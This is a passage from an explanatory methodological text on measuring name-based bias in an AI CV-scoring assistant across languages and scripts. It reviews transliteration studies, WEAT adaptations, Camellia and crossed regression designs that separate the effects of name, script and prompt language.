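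For the CV test, the dictionaries released with *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration* (2018) may be the most convenient place to start. They come from Wikidata, contain only personal names and include an English-to-Russian dictionary. According to Sälevä and Lignos, every entry is a single word, which suits a tester who looks up given names and surnames separately.

Wikidata's coverage falls quickly outside the largest languages. Gopal and colleagues needed 760 names in Malayalam, a language of southern India. They chose familiar figures, but Wikidata had the exact form for only 171 of the names.

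When a database has no entry, the tester needs a converter. Sälevä and Lignos trained a small translation model on their own data and counted how often its first answer matched the Wikidata label exactly:

| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 45.2% | 42.4% |
| Arabic | 30.8% | 46.5% |
| Hebrew | 17.7% | 37.3% |
| Japanese | 29.5% | 27.0% |
| Thai | 38.6% | 14.6% |

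Hebrew omits most vowels, so the model has to guess them when transliterating into English but only has to drop them when transliterating from English. Sälevä and Lignos suspect that Thai is harder to transliterate into because of its vowel marks, though its silent letters probably also contribute. These figures include organisations and places, and some English labels contain a word that is missing from the label in the other language, so accuracy for people's names alone may be higher.

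Rule-based converters always give an answer, and give it consistently, but they don't account for usage. Unidecode, a popular free tool, converts every Chinese character to its Mandarin reading, so the Japanese surname 田中 becomes Tian Zhong instead of Tanaka. Hand-written rules are more dependable for grouping spellings of a name than for creating them. *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration* describes an early news-monitoring system that converted each name to a simplified internal form so that its variants would match.

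Language models have learned some customary spellings from their training data. *Beyond Specialization* (Azam, Sadique and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with IndicXlit, a specialised converter, on converting romanized words into the scripts of ten Indian languages. GPT-4.5 (2025) beat IndicXlit on Indian personal and place names in every language. Its exact-match accuracy was highest in Hindi (73.1%, against 60.9% for IndicXlit) and lowest in Malayalam (39.1%, against 36.7%).

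Exact matching is strict, because one different letter counts as a complete failure. Azam and colleagues therefore also report the character error rate:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{\text{number of single-character edits between output and reference}}{\text{number of characters in the reference}}$$

GPT-4.5's rate for Indian names in Hindi was 0.068, or about one edit for every 15 characters.

The models made some errors that no rule-based converter would make. GPT-4o translated the romanized word "asieen" into the Marathi word for "Asian" instead of transliterating it. It also wrote the American place name Fayetteville in Gujarati as "ફayetteville", converting only the first letter. The study didn't test conversion from Indian scripts into Latin letters, which an English CV would require.

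A tester should try any converter on names before using it on a list, because good results on ordinary text may not carry over. In *ParsTranslit* (2025), a study of conversion between the Tajik and Persian alphabets, every system had the most difficulty with names.

### The same people in Devanagari and in Latin letters

A model may not treat a name's forms in two scripts as the same name, even when both are spelled correctly. Gopal and colleagues tested this with 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each pair belonging to one person, such as George Eliot and her birth name, Mary Anne Evans. Each name was attested in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi.

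The researchers asked models whether two names referred to the same person, and changed the script of each name independently. They used three wordings of the question and swapped whether A or B meant "yes", so that a model that tended to choose A would not score higher. For each item, they also paired the person with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation. Lady Gaga, for example, was paired with the actress Reese Witherspoon.

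Qwen2.5-7B (2024) recognised the following shares of the same-person pairs:

| Script of the two names | Questions in Marathi | Questions in Hindi | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Devanagari | 8.5% | 16.4% | 28.2% |
| Devanagari, then Latin | 29.4% | 45.2% | 61.3% |
| Latin, then Devanagari | 35.0% | 52.2% | 66.0% |
| Both Latin | 35.1% | 41.1% | 56.3% |

The model was right about at least 98.6% of the different-person pairs in every condition because it nearly always answered "no". It answered "no" even more often with Devanagari names. Much of the deficit came from this reluctance to answer "yes" rather than from missing knowledge. Adding a fixed amount to the model's score for "yes" raised its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair from 52.5% to 87.9% for Devanagari names and Marathi questions. A smaller loss was real, since the model's scores separated the two kinds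 of pair slightly less well in Devanagari.

Indian names had almost no advantage in an Indian script. When the questions were in Marathi and both names were in Devanagari, Qwen recognised 9.4% of the pairs for people of Indian origin and 8.3% for foreigners.

Results differed for other models. With Marathi questions and names in Devanagari, Gemma-2-2b (2024) accepted 91.8% of the same-person pairs, but also about three quarters of the different-person pairs. Also with Marathi questions, writing both names in Latin letters instead of Devanagari raised accuracy on same-person pairs by 25.8 points for Mistral-Small-24B (2025), but by only 6.9 points for Sarvam-M (2025), a model of the same size adapted to Indian languages.

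Gopal and colleagues repeated the test in Malayalam with 374 of the same pairs. Qwen recognised 5.3% of them in Malayalam script and 48.8% in Latin letters, a gap of 43.5 points. With Marathi questions, it recognised 10.4% of these pairs in Devanagari and 41.0% in Latin letters, a gap of 30.6 points. The Malayalam result is harder to interpret because software produced 571 of the 760 Malayalam spellings. A Malayalam speaker checked them and rejected none, but some acceptable spellings may still be rare in the model's training data, which could account for part of the larger gap.

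### Shorter names with the wrong spelling

Tokenization could explain the difference between scripts. Models process text in tokens, and Qwen split Devanagari names into an average of 16.5 tokens but their attested Latin forms into 5.7. If this fragmentation were the problem, any conversion into Latin letters should help.

Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic romanization schemes, which reduced the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens. This removed 56% to 81% of the extra tokens but did not reliably improve the model's answers. Qwen's overall accuracy on the pairs set aside for testing was:

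| Form of the names | Questions in Marathi | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 53.7% | 66.7% |
| Automatic romanization (five schemes) | 52.3–54.8% | 55.0–57.9% |
| Attested Latin form | 70.6% | 78.1% |

With English questions, the automatic romanizations did worse than the original script. They reproduced the attested Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names. Gandhi became "gamdhi", and Eliot became "iliyata" because the schemes wrote out vowels that Devanagari implies but speakers don't pronounce. "Naremdra modi" differs from Narendra Modi by a single letter, yet the researchers report that even such close spellings did far worse than the attested forms. Adding the romanization in brackets after the Devanagari name worked better with English questions, giving accuracy between 67.1% and 73.3%, but this was still lower than with the attested form.

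Fragmentation has some effect. The more a name was split in Devanagari relative to Latin, the more it tended to gain from the change to Latin letters, but the correlation was only about 0.15. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Gemma also split Devanagari names into about 10 and 9 tokens respectively, far fewer than Qwen, and the script still affected both models.

The experiment can't show whether the models had trouble because spellings were wrong or because they were unfamiliar, since "gamdhi" is both. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test correct but uncommon spellings. One such spelling is Iuliia, the official passport form, which looks odd to most English readers.

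Changing the script and changing to an unfamiliar spelling are therefore different manipulations. Suppose the assistant gives the same English CV 73 points under Юлия, 72.5 under Yulia and 70 under Ûliâ. The change of script lowers the score by half a point, and the unfamiliar spelling lowers it by another 2.5. A tester who compared only Юлия with Ûliâ would wrongly attribute the whole 3-point drop to the script.

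The same mistake can create a false gap between groups. On an English CV, Anglo-American names already have their usual spelling, while Russian and Chinese names have been converted from another script. If the tester converts the Russian names by rule, any penalty for odd spelling affects only those names and looks like bias against Russians.

### Six names into Cyrillic and back

The table below shows two names from each group of the CV test in their usual Cyrillic forms, then converted back into Latin letters under the rules for current Russian passports. The error rate measures how much the result differs from the original spelling, ignoring spaces and capitalization.

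| English CV | Russian CV | Back by passport rules | CER | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Baker | Эмили Бейкер | Emili Beiker | 30% | The English spelling |
| George Hughes | Джордж Хьюз | Dzhordzh Khiuz | 83% | Nearly everything an English reader would recognise |
| Yulia Shcherbakova | Юлия Щербакова | Iuliia Shcherbakova | 12% | Only the most common spelling |
| Alexey Solovyov | Алексей Соловьёв | Aleksei Solovev | 36% | The soft sign (ь) and the letter ё |
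| Wang Wei | Ван Вэй | Van Vei | 43% | The difference between Wang and Wan |
| Zhang Xiaomei | Чжан Сяомэй | Chzhan Siaomei | 33% | The difference between Zhang and Zhan |

The Chinese names had already lost their characters and tones in pinyin. Russian spelling still distinguishes the surnames Wang (Ван) and Wan (Вань), but the passport rules drop the soft sign, so both become Van. An English-speaking recruiter might well mistake Van Vei for a Dutch or Vietnamese name.

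The error rate does not reliably show which spellings are usable. Aleksei Solovev has a higher rate than Emili Beiker, but Russian passports use the spelling Aleksei Solovev, while an Emily Baker from Boston would never write her name as Emili Beiker. For the Anglo-American and Chinese names, the tester should store both the Latin and Cyrillic forms and never generate the Latin from the Cyrillic.

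The Russian names need several Latin forms. A woman named Юлия may apply as Yulia, Julia or Iuliia, so the list should include all three and mark one as the main form. The entry for 王伟 should contain the characters, Wang Wei and Ван Вэй. It can also include Wong Wai, the usual romanization in Hong Kong, labeled as a regional variant.

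## Choosing names for a test in another language

After settling the spellings, the tester still has to decide which names to use in the Russian version of the test. The tester can adapt an English name for another language in three ways, and each changes what the test measures.

| Choice | On the Russian CV | What the score responds to | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Emily Baker | A foreign name in a foreign script | Applicants really write their names this way, or the test needs one identical string in every language |
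| Transliterate | Эмили Бейкер | A foreign name written the local way | The question is how a Russian-language system treats foreigners |
| Replace | Анна Иванова | A local name in the same role | The question is whether a bias found in English, such as gender bias, also occurs in Russian |

*μ²-Bench* (2026) tests methods for making models forget selected information in several languages. Its translation instructions require every word to be translated except the person's name, which must stay in Latin letters, character for character. This works when the name only has to identify someone. In a bias probe, however, a name like Emily Baker would stand out in Cyrillic text, and only a design that crosses names with alphabets could separate the effect of the name from that of the alphabet.

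*Cultivar* (2026), a translation benchmark, starts from sentences that translators had produced from English originals, so even the non-English versions had English-centred content. It prompts a model to replace the people, places and organisations in both halves of a sentence pair with local ones while keeping the grammar, tone and length. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), the Spanish and Catalan versions of the BBQ stereotype questions, also replace American references with Spanish ones. Where the English names were gender-neutral, the team wrote "persona" ("person") to keep the ambiguity, so those items no longer test a name.

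Translation can also add names. According to the survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), some researchers translate English pronouns as gendered names such as John and Mary. A sentence that indicated only gender then suggests a nationality too.

Using the same names in both languages does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose the CV-scoring assistant adds 2 points for any name that is ordinary in the language of the CV. Anglo-American names then score 2 points above Russian ones in English and 2 points below them in Russian. A tester might report that the bias had reversed, although the assistant applies the same rule in both languages.

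### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a useful example because researchers have adapted it to more than twenty languages and handled its names in several ways. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with categories, but used the similarity of word embeddings instead of reaction times.

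Each test has two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In the sixth test, as *Mind Your Bias* (2022) lists it, the targets are eight men's names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill) and eight women's names (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna). The attributes are career words such as "salary" and family words such as "wedding". The association of a name $w$ is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words:

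$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two lists' average associations, divided by the standard deviation over all the names:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x,A,B) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is a small example with invented similarities:

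| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The men's names average 0.11 and the women's −0.07, a difference of 0.18. The standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.095, so $d$ is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for lists of equal length. A high $d$ means that the two lists separate cleanly, even if they are not far apart. If all four associations were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be about 1.9.

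A permutation test then compares the result with every other way of dividing the same names into two lists. Four names can be divided into two lists of two in only six ways, so a separation this clean has a one-in-six chance of arising by chance alone. Sixteen names can be divided into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways.

### What happened to the names in XWEAT and WEATHub

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated WEAT into six languages, including Russian and Turkish, and called the result XWEAT. Native speakers corrected the machine translations of ordinary words, but the English names were left unchanged. The researchers then discarded any test in which 20% or less of the words in one of the lists appeared in a language's embedding vocabulary. This removed the three tests that compare European-American with African-American names and the one that compares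 older with younger people's names. The test of men's and women's names remained because names like Paul and Lisa also appear in other languages' Wikipedias.

The effect sizes ranged from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian, with English at 1.83. Lauscher and Glavaš concluded that gender bias was highest in Turkish and Russian, but differences of a few hundredths close to the maximum of 2 are weak evidence for that. The Russian score is also based on English names in Latin letters, which in Russian text tend to appear in song titles and references, and it leaves out Russian names such as Ivan and Anna. Under the 20% rule, a list of eight names passes with only two present, so the scores for two languages may be based on different names.

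Missing words can also distort a list within English. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) used one of the racial name tests on Twitter text and had to drop the African-American names that did not occur there, then removed the same number of European-American names at random to keep the lists equal in length. The European-American list was left with 11 men's and 9 women's names and the African-American list with 15 men's and 5 women's, so the test of race partly compares genders.

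In *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues covered 24 languages besides English with a dataset called WEATHub. They left out the tests comparing European-American and African-American names because the contrast means little in most of those languages. They also left out the test comparing older and younger people's names because they found its categories too vague. For the remaining lists, they asked native speakers to correct the translations and add five local words per category. The Greek annotator, for example, added "anemone" to the flowers.

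The lists could now differ in length, so the researchers replaced the sums in WEAT's original test statistic with means. If every name leans towards career by 0.05, a list of 8 names has a sum of 0.40 and a list of 13 has a sum of 0.65, which looks like a difference between the groups even though both have a mean of 0.05.

Adding local names to imported ones is a doubtful compromise. In a list of eight English names and five local ones, the English names get 62% of the weight, so the score can't be used to answer either the question about foreigners or the one about local men and women. The choice of words clearly affected some results. In German, gender bias was significant with Google's translations but not with human translations plus the local and gendered words. Because the translations, the local words and the gendered words all changed together, we can't tell which one mattered.

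Where an American contrast between names has no meaning, a test can use a local one instead. Surnames in India often reveal religion or caste, so Mukherjee and colleagues also tested how Hindi surnames associate with adjectives to measure religious bias. The effect size was 1.41 in DistilmBERT, a multilingual model from 2019. This test shares no names with the American ones, but it is closer to their purpose than a Hindi transliteration of Jamel and Greg would be.

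### Swapping the names in Japanese and Russian

Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022) compared transliterated and local names directly in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*. Masked language models, an older type, fill in missing words instead of writing answers. Native speakers translated 262 pairs of English sentences into Japanese and Russian. Each pair has a stereotypical sentence, such as "He is a doctor", and the same sentence with the gender changed. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher likelihood, so 50 means no preference.

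The researchers then replaced the transliterated English names with local names of the same gender, drawn at random from the ten most popular for each gender:

| Model | Transliterated names | Local names | Change in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, base, subwords | 52.67 | 52.29 | −1 |
| Japanese, large, subwords | 56.87 | 54.58 | −6 |
| Japanese, base, characters | 48.47 | 48.47 | 0 |
| Japanese, large, characters | 55.73 | 53.44 | −6 |
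| Russian, Wikipedia and news | 46.95 | 47.33 | +1 |
| Russian, subtitles and social media | 48.85 | 48.09 | −2 |

Kaneko and colleagues describe the scores of the Japanese base models and both Russian models as almost the same, and conclude that transliterated English names are good enough for evaluating bias. No score crosses 50, which supports their conclusion. But the distance from 50 shrinks by a third in one of the two large Japanese models (from 6.87 to 4.58) and by 40% in the other (from 5.73 to 3.44).

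The scores are also too close to 50 for their stability to prove much, because changing the names can't reduce a model's measured bias by much if there was little to begin with. If a model chose between the sentences by tossing a coin, its score over 262 pairs would have a standard error of 3.1 points. Only one of the twelve scores, 56.87, is more than two standard errors from 50, although the study marks all twelve as significant using a different test.

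The totals may also hide changes in individual pairs. A drop of six could mean that six pairs flipped, or that twenty flipped one way and fourteen the other. Many sentences mark gender with a pronoun or noun, and a pair without a name can't change. If, for illustration, 60 of the 262 pairs contained names, six flips would be 10% of the pairs that could change. In Russian, verb endings often show gender too, so the name matters less as a cue.

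In one of the study's example sentences, about a nurse, シェリー (Shelly) became 美咲 (Misaki). The name changed from katakana, the script for foreign words, to Chinese characters, so for Japanese the experiment measured the combined effect of a new name and a new script.

Even at face value, the result shows only that a gender bias score held up reasonably well in two languages when the names were foreign. The experiment did not compare foreigners with locals, so it does not support treating transliterated and local names as interchangeable in a test of nationality. It also does not show how a current chatbot would respond to less popular names.

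### The same English names in six regions

The same names can behave differently even within one language. Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2025), in *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, trained separate embeddings on English web pages from six regions, with 282,000 text samples for each, and ran WEAT's original lists on all of them:

| Region | Men's and women's names, career and family | European-American and African-American names, pleasant and unpleasant |
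|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| Africa | 1.80 | 0.01 |
| Oceania | 1.73 | 0.49 |
| Europe | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| Asia | 1.51 | −0.45 |
| South America | −0.57 | 1.13 |

Borah and colleagues interpret these results as regional differences in bias. They also ran a reaction-time test with six South American volunteers, who showed a slight reversal of the association of women with family and men with career, but only by 0.02 seconds. Another possible explanation is that names like Greg and Donna are rare in English pages from Chile, Colombia and Brazil, so their embeddings are unreliable. The reported significance levels also call for caution, because the African effect of 0.008 has a p-value of 0.00001, and a permutation test should not give such a low p-value for an effect so close to zero.

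For a later experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 for ten common men's names and ten common women's names in each region, and local annotators approved them all. The African list includes Mandela, which is a surname, and Simba and Nala, which many readers will know from *The Lion King*. Eight of the ten women's names for Europe are also on the North American list. Even a list approved by local annotators can evidently include names that are stereotyped rather than typical, or that aren't specific to the region.

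### Local and Western names in nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) puts local and Western names side by side in the local language. It covers nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Urdu and Hindi. Its 19,530 entities are first names, authors, foods, drinks, places and sports clubs. Every Western entity has a version in all nine languages, and every entity has an English form.

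Finding local names took more work than translating Western ones. Wikidata had only 37 Pakistani names in Urdu, so the team searched web pages for phrases like "brother named" and had native speakers sort the results. Wikidata's Korean, Chinese and Japanese names were largely outdated. For example, many Korean women born in the mid-twentieth century have names with "suk" or "mi", while Seo-yun is a typical recent choice. The team used government name statistics for Korean and Chinese. For Japanese, it used a popular name generator and had annotators check the output.

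The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B (all 2024) and Gemma 3 27B (2025). One task used sentences that only a local entity fits, such as one about a well-known Chinese basketball commentator. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model gives a Western entity $b_j$ a higher probability than a local one $a_i$ in the context $c$:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{N M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[P(b_j \mid c) > P(a_i \mid c)\big]$$

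A model that used the context correctly should score near zero, but most scores were between 30% and 40%. Scores were only slightly higher in sentences that fit entities from any culture.

These figures combine all six kinds of entity, so they are weak evidence about names alone. An entity's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which tends to give longer names lower probabilities. In the researchers' examples, the Chinese name Weili has two Chinese characters and the Western name Valentina (瓦伦蒂娜) has four. If each character were a token with a probability of 0.1, Weili would get 0.01 and Valentina 0.0001, whatever the model associated with either culture.

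In another task, the models had to find an entity in a paragraph, and the language made a large difference. Gemma found 81.8% of the Pakistani entities in Urdu paragraphs but only 60.6% of the Western ones. In the English versions, it found 99.5% and 95.0%. In Vietnamese, Llama did better on Western entities, finding 88.3% of them and 74.8% of the local ones, with almost no gap in English. The gaps between cultures were usually smaller in English, but Llama's gap for Pakistani entities was larger in English than in Urdu. An English test therefore can't replace one in the local language, even when the entities are the same.

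### Frequency and familiarity

Replacing Эмили with Анна changes the culture that the name signals. It also replaces a name that is rare in Russian text with one of the most common, and this difference in frequency alone can affect a model.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found how misleading this can be. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, adapted an embedding model to each area, and ran WEAT with Black and White names. The scores correlated with five other measures of racial attitudes and segregation, including a correlation of 0.23 with the Implicit Association Test. Three of the five correlations had an unexpected direction, with more racial resentment, for example, going with less measured bias.

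All five lost significance once the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to White ones. The correlation with the Implicit Association Test fell to 0.06. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, even if nobody writes anything negative about its bearers. Black names were rare on Twitter in places where few Black Americans lived, and WEAT scores showed more bias there.

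XWEAT's English results also suggest that less common names give less stable scores. Embeddings from three algorithms trained on the same Wikipedia text gave effect sizes between 1.75 and 1.83 on the test of common men's and women's names, but −0.28, −0.09 and 1.16 on the first racial name test.

Van Loon and colleagues tested only one kind of word embedding, so chatbots may not share this exact mechanism. But the models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested also tended to favour more popular names, so the confound is worth checking for in a CV probe. Suppose the assistant gives the Russian CV 71.5 points under Эмили and 73 under Анна. The tester then tries Ариадна (Ariadna), a real but uncommon Russian name, and the CV gets 72. If Ариадна occurs about as often in Russian text as Эмили, and the two effects add up, then half a point of the 1.5-point difference between Эмили and Анна comes from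 the change of culture and one point from familiarity.

Whether to remove the effect of familiarity depends on what the test is meant to measure. A real applicant named Emily would have an unfamiliar name in Moscow, and if that lowers her score by a point, the company should know. But a tester who used such names to compare gender bias in English and Russian would be comparing women with familiar names to women with unfamiliar ones.

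### Equivalent lists instead of identical ones

Two lists are equivalent when their names play the same part in their own languages, even if they have no name in common. Four rules help to build them:

1. **Name the contrast before the names.** Men and women exist in every target country, but European-American and African-American do not. If the contrast has no local counterpart, drop the test for that language.
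2. **Match shares instead of ranks.** If 8 in every 1,000 American women born around 1996 have a certain name, look for one that about 8 in every 1,000 Russian women of that age have. The tenth most popular name may be far more common in one country than in the other.
3. **Balance the lists within each language.** A gender gap compares men's and women's names in the same language, so these should be about equally common there. Count them in text as well as among people, because Владимир (Vladimir) appears in Russian news far more often than the number of young Vladimirs would suggest.
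4. **Report imported and local names separately.** Pooling them, as WEATHub's design does, hides which of the two produced a gap.

The company needs two sets of name lists. To test how the assistant treats the three groups of applicants, the tester should use the same invented people in both languages, with the Anglo-American and Chinese names transliterated on the Russian CV. To compare gender gaps between the languages, the tester should use American men's and women's names in English and equivalent Russian names in Russian. Emily Baker would appear in both languages in the first test, but only in English in the second.

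## Separating the name from the script, the prompt language and the region

Suppose the tester gives the assistant English CVs with Anglo-American names and Russian CVs with Russian names, and the Russian CVs score 3 points lower on average. The names differ, but so do the alphabet and language of the rest of the text, and perhaps the city, university and currency. The tester can't tell from the two averages which of these differences lowered the score.

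Published tests often can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of the prompt language. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), on 60 Japanese CVs under 12 men's and 12 women's names. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The comparison between men and women is sound because both had the same Japanese prompts and CV format. But if the effect differed in size from that in an English-language study, nobody could tell whether the names, the language or the format was responsible. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) put Spanish, Zulu, Twi, Japanese and Chinese names into English-language résumés only, so it can't show how the models treat those names in their own languages.

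### The crossed design

A crossed design tests every combination. For the CV-scoring assistant, each name appears in Latin and in Cyrillic letters, and each of these forms appears in an English and in a Russian prompt. "Prompt" here means the instructions and the whole CV apart from the name. With Anglo-American and Russian names, this gives eight combinations, or cells, and the following regression:

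$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 L + \beta_4 GS + \beta_5 GL + \beta_6 SL + \beta_7 GSL + u_{\text{name}} + v_{\text{CV}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score, $G$ is 1 for an Anglo-American name and 0 for a Russian one, $S$ is 1 for Cyrillic letters and 0 for Latin ones, and $L$ is 1 for a Russian prompt and 0 for an English one. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for names and CVs that consistently score unusually high or low, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The products are interactions, which measure how far the effect of one factor depends on another.

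The gap between the two groups in any cell is

$$\text{Gap}(S,L) = \beta_1 + \beta_4 S + \beta_5 L + \beta_7 SL$$

The coefficients $\beta_2$, $\beta_3$ and $\beta_6$ drop out because they affect both groups equally. If the assistant marks every Russian-language CV down by 2 points, the gap between the groups stays the same. Such general effects can be large. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had five models judge how urgent medical messages in Indian languages and Nepali were. Accuracy was 5.4 points lower on average when the same content was written in Latin letters. No names were involved. A tester who compares one group in Cyrillic with another in Latin letters risks counting such an effect as bias against a group.

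Each language also needs a baseline CV with no name, to show whether a gap comes from one group being scored higher or the other being scored lower. Suppose that in Russian prompts with Cyrillic names, CVs with Russian names average 71 and those with Anglo-American names average 68. If the CV without a name scores 71, the assistant is marking down the CVs with Anglo-American names, and if it scores 68, the assistant is marking up the ones with Russian names.

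The baseline can still reveal identity after the name is removed. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), deleting surface cues made identity labels harder to recover in English and Chinese but not in French, where grammatical agreement still revealed them. Russian verbs also mark gender, so the Russian baseline needs the gender-neutral wording too. The placeholder can also cause refusals. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a privacy filter's tag, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. A plain "Applicant 17" is safer, and the tester should count refusals separately in every cell.

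The tester should run all the cells in random order over the same days. Facchini found that one model's premium for elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size after a year, though the model was still available under its 2025 name. If the tester ran the English prompts in spring and the Russian ones in autumn, the effect of an unannounced update could be mistaken for an effect of language.

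### Dividing a change of seven points

Here are illustrative results for three of the four combinations of prompt and script:

| Prompt | Names | Anglo-American score minus Russian score |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | +4 |
| Russian | Latin | +2 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | −3 |

Only the prompt language changes between the first and second rows, so language accounts for −2 ($\beta_5$). Only the script changes between the second and third, so script accounts for −5 ($\beta_4 + \beta_7$). Researchers with only the first and last rows would see the gap move by −7, from favouring Anglo-American names to favouring Russian ones, but could not separate the effect of language from that of script. Changing only the language leaves the Anglo-American names ahead, so the most natural conclusion from those two rows, that the assistant prefers local names in each language, would be mostly wrong here.

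The division can still depend on the order of the steps. The missing row is an English prompt with Cyrillic names. If its gap is −1, script accounts for −5 in English as well, and the two effects add up. If its gap is +3, script accounts for only −1 in English, and changing the language then accounts for −6. Both orders end at −3, but in this second case they attribute different amounts to script and language. An English CV headed "Анна Иванова" is rare, though an application form can produce one by copying a name from a Russian profile. The row is worth including because it shows whether script and prompt language interact.

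Gopal and colleagues tested whether models recognise one person under two names, using all four combinations of script (Devanagari or Latin) and question language (Marathi or English). Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters improved the results of Qwen2.5-7B (2024) by 26.6 points with Marathi questions and 28.1 with English ones, so the effects of script and language were almost additive. Mistral-Small-24B (2025) gained 25.8 points in Marathi and 40.4 in English, so assuming additivity for that model would have led to an error of about 15 points.

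A further experiment separated the script of the names from the language of the question inside Qwen. The researchers copied the model's internal state from a run with names in Latin script into a Marathi run with names in Devanagari, and measured how much the model's score for "yes" rose. It rose by 5.97 when the copied state came from a run with a Marathi question and by 6.26 when the question was in English. A state copied from an English run with Devanagari names raised it by only 0.11. The script of the names therefore mattered far more than the language of the question. The test used few items, and recognising a person is a different task from scoring a CV, but the result shows that a model can respond to script and language separately.

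Using only two groups leaves one more ambiguity. Latin is the native script of the Anglo-American names and Cyrillic of the Russian ones. If the assistant gives 2.5 extra points to any name in its native script, the gap moves by −5 when the script changes from Latin to Cyrillic, as in the example. It would also move by −5 if the assistant took 5 points off Anglo-American names in Cyrillic and the script had no effect on the Russian names' scores. Comparison with the Chinese names can distinguish these explanations because neither script is native to them. The gap between Anglo-American and Chinese names would move by −2.5 under the first explanation and by −5 under the second.

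A single bias score per model does not show any of this. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) ranks eleven models by the average size of their gaps across several scenarios and languages, ignoring direction. By this measure, the three gaps in the example have an average size of 3, the same as for an assistant that favours Anglo-American names by 3 points in every cell.

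### Nine groups in five combinations

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo carried out part of a crossed design with their 45,000 names, which covered nine groups: Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai, White American, Black American and Hispanic. They gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2024) only a person's full name, and the models predicted the person's mathematics score and rated the person's authenticity.

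| Prompt | Names in Latin letters | Names in Chinese characters | Names in Thai script |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chinese | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Thai | Tested | Not tested | Tested |

Five combinations, two tasks and two models make 20 conditions, so one answer per name in each condition gives the study's 900,000 responses. In each condition, a regression estimated the effect of each group, and the researchers ranked the nine groups by these estimates. They then compared rankings with Spearman's correlation:

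$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a group's places in two rankings and $n$ is the number of groups. With nine groups, the formula becomes $1 - \sum d^2 / 120$. Its value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

DeepSeek's mathematics ranking barely changed. All ten correlations among its five conditions were at least 0.90, with Chinese names always first, Russian names second, and White, Hispanic and Black names in the last three places. GPT-4o-mini's rankings depended on the script:

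| Pairs of GPT-4o-mini's mathematics rankings | Number of pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters in both | 3 | 0.94 |
| Chinese characters and Thai script | 1 | 0.97 |
| Latin letters and one of the other scripts | 6 | 0.66 |

The first row is good evidence about the effect of prompt language because the names stayed in Latin letters throughout. The order of the groups changed little between English, Chinese and Thai prompts. The third row is harder to interpret because the prompt language changed along with the script in four of its six pairs. The other two pairs keep the language fixed and so isolate the effect of script. With Thai prompts, Chinese names ranked first in Latin letters and sixth in Thai script. White names ranked third in Latin letters and first in both of the other scripts.

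On authenticity, GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last with English prompts and Latin letters, and first with Thai prompts and Thai script. With Thai prompts and Latin letters, it still placed them in the lower half for authenticity and mathematics, so most of the rise came with the script. The comparison is clearer for DeepSeek, which, with Thai prompts, ranked Thai names fifth in Latin letters and first in Thai script, where they scored 6 points above the average of all groups.

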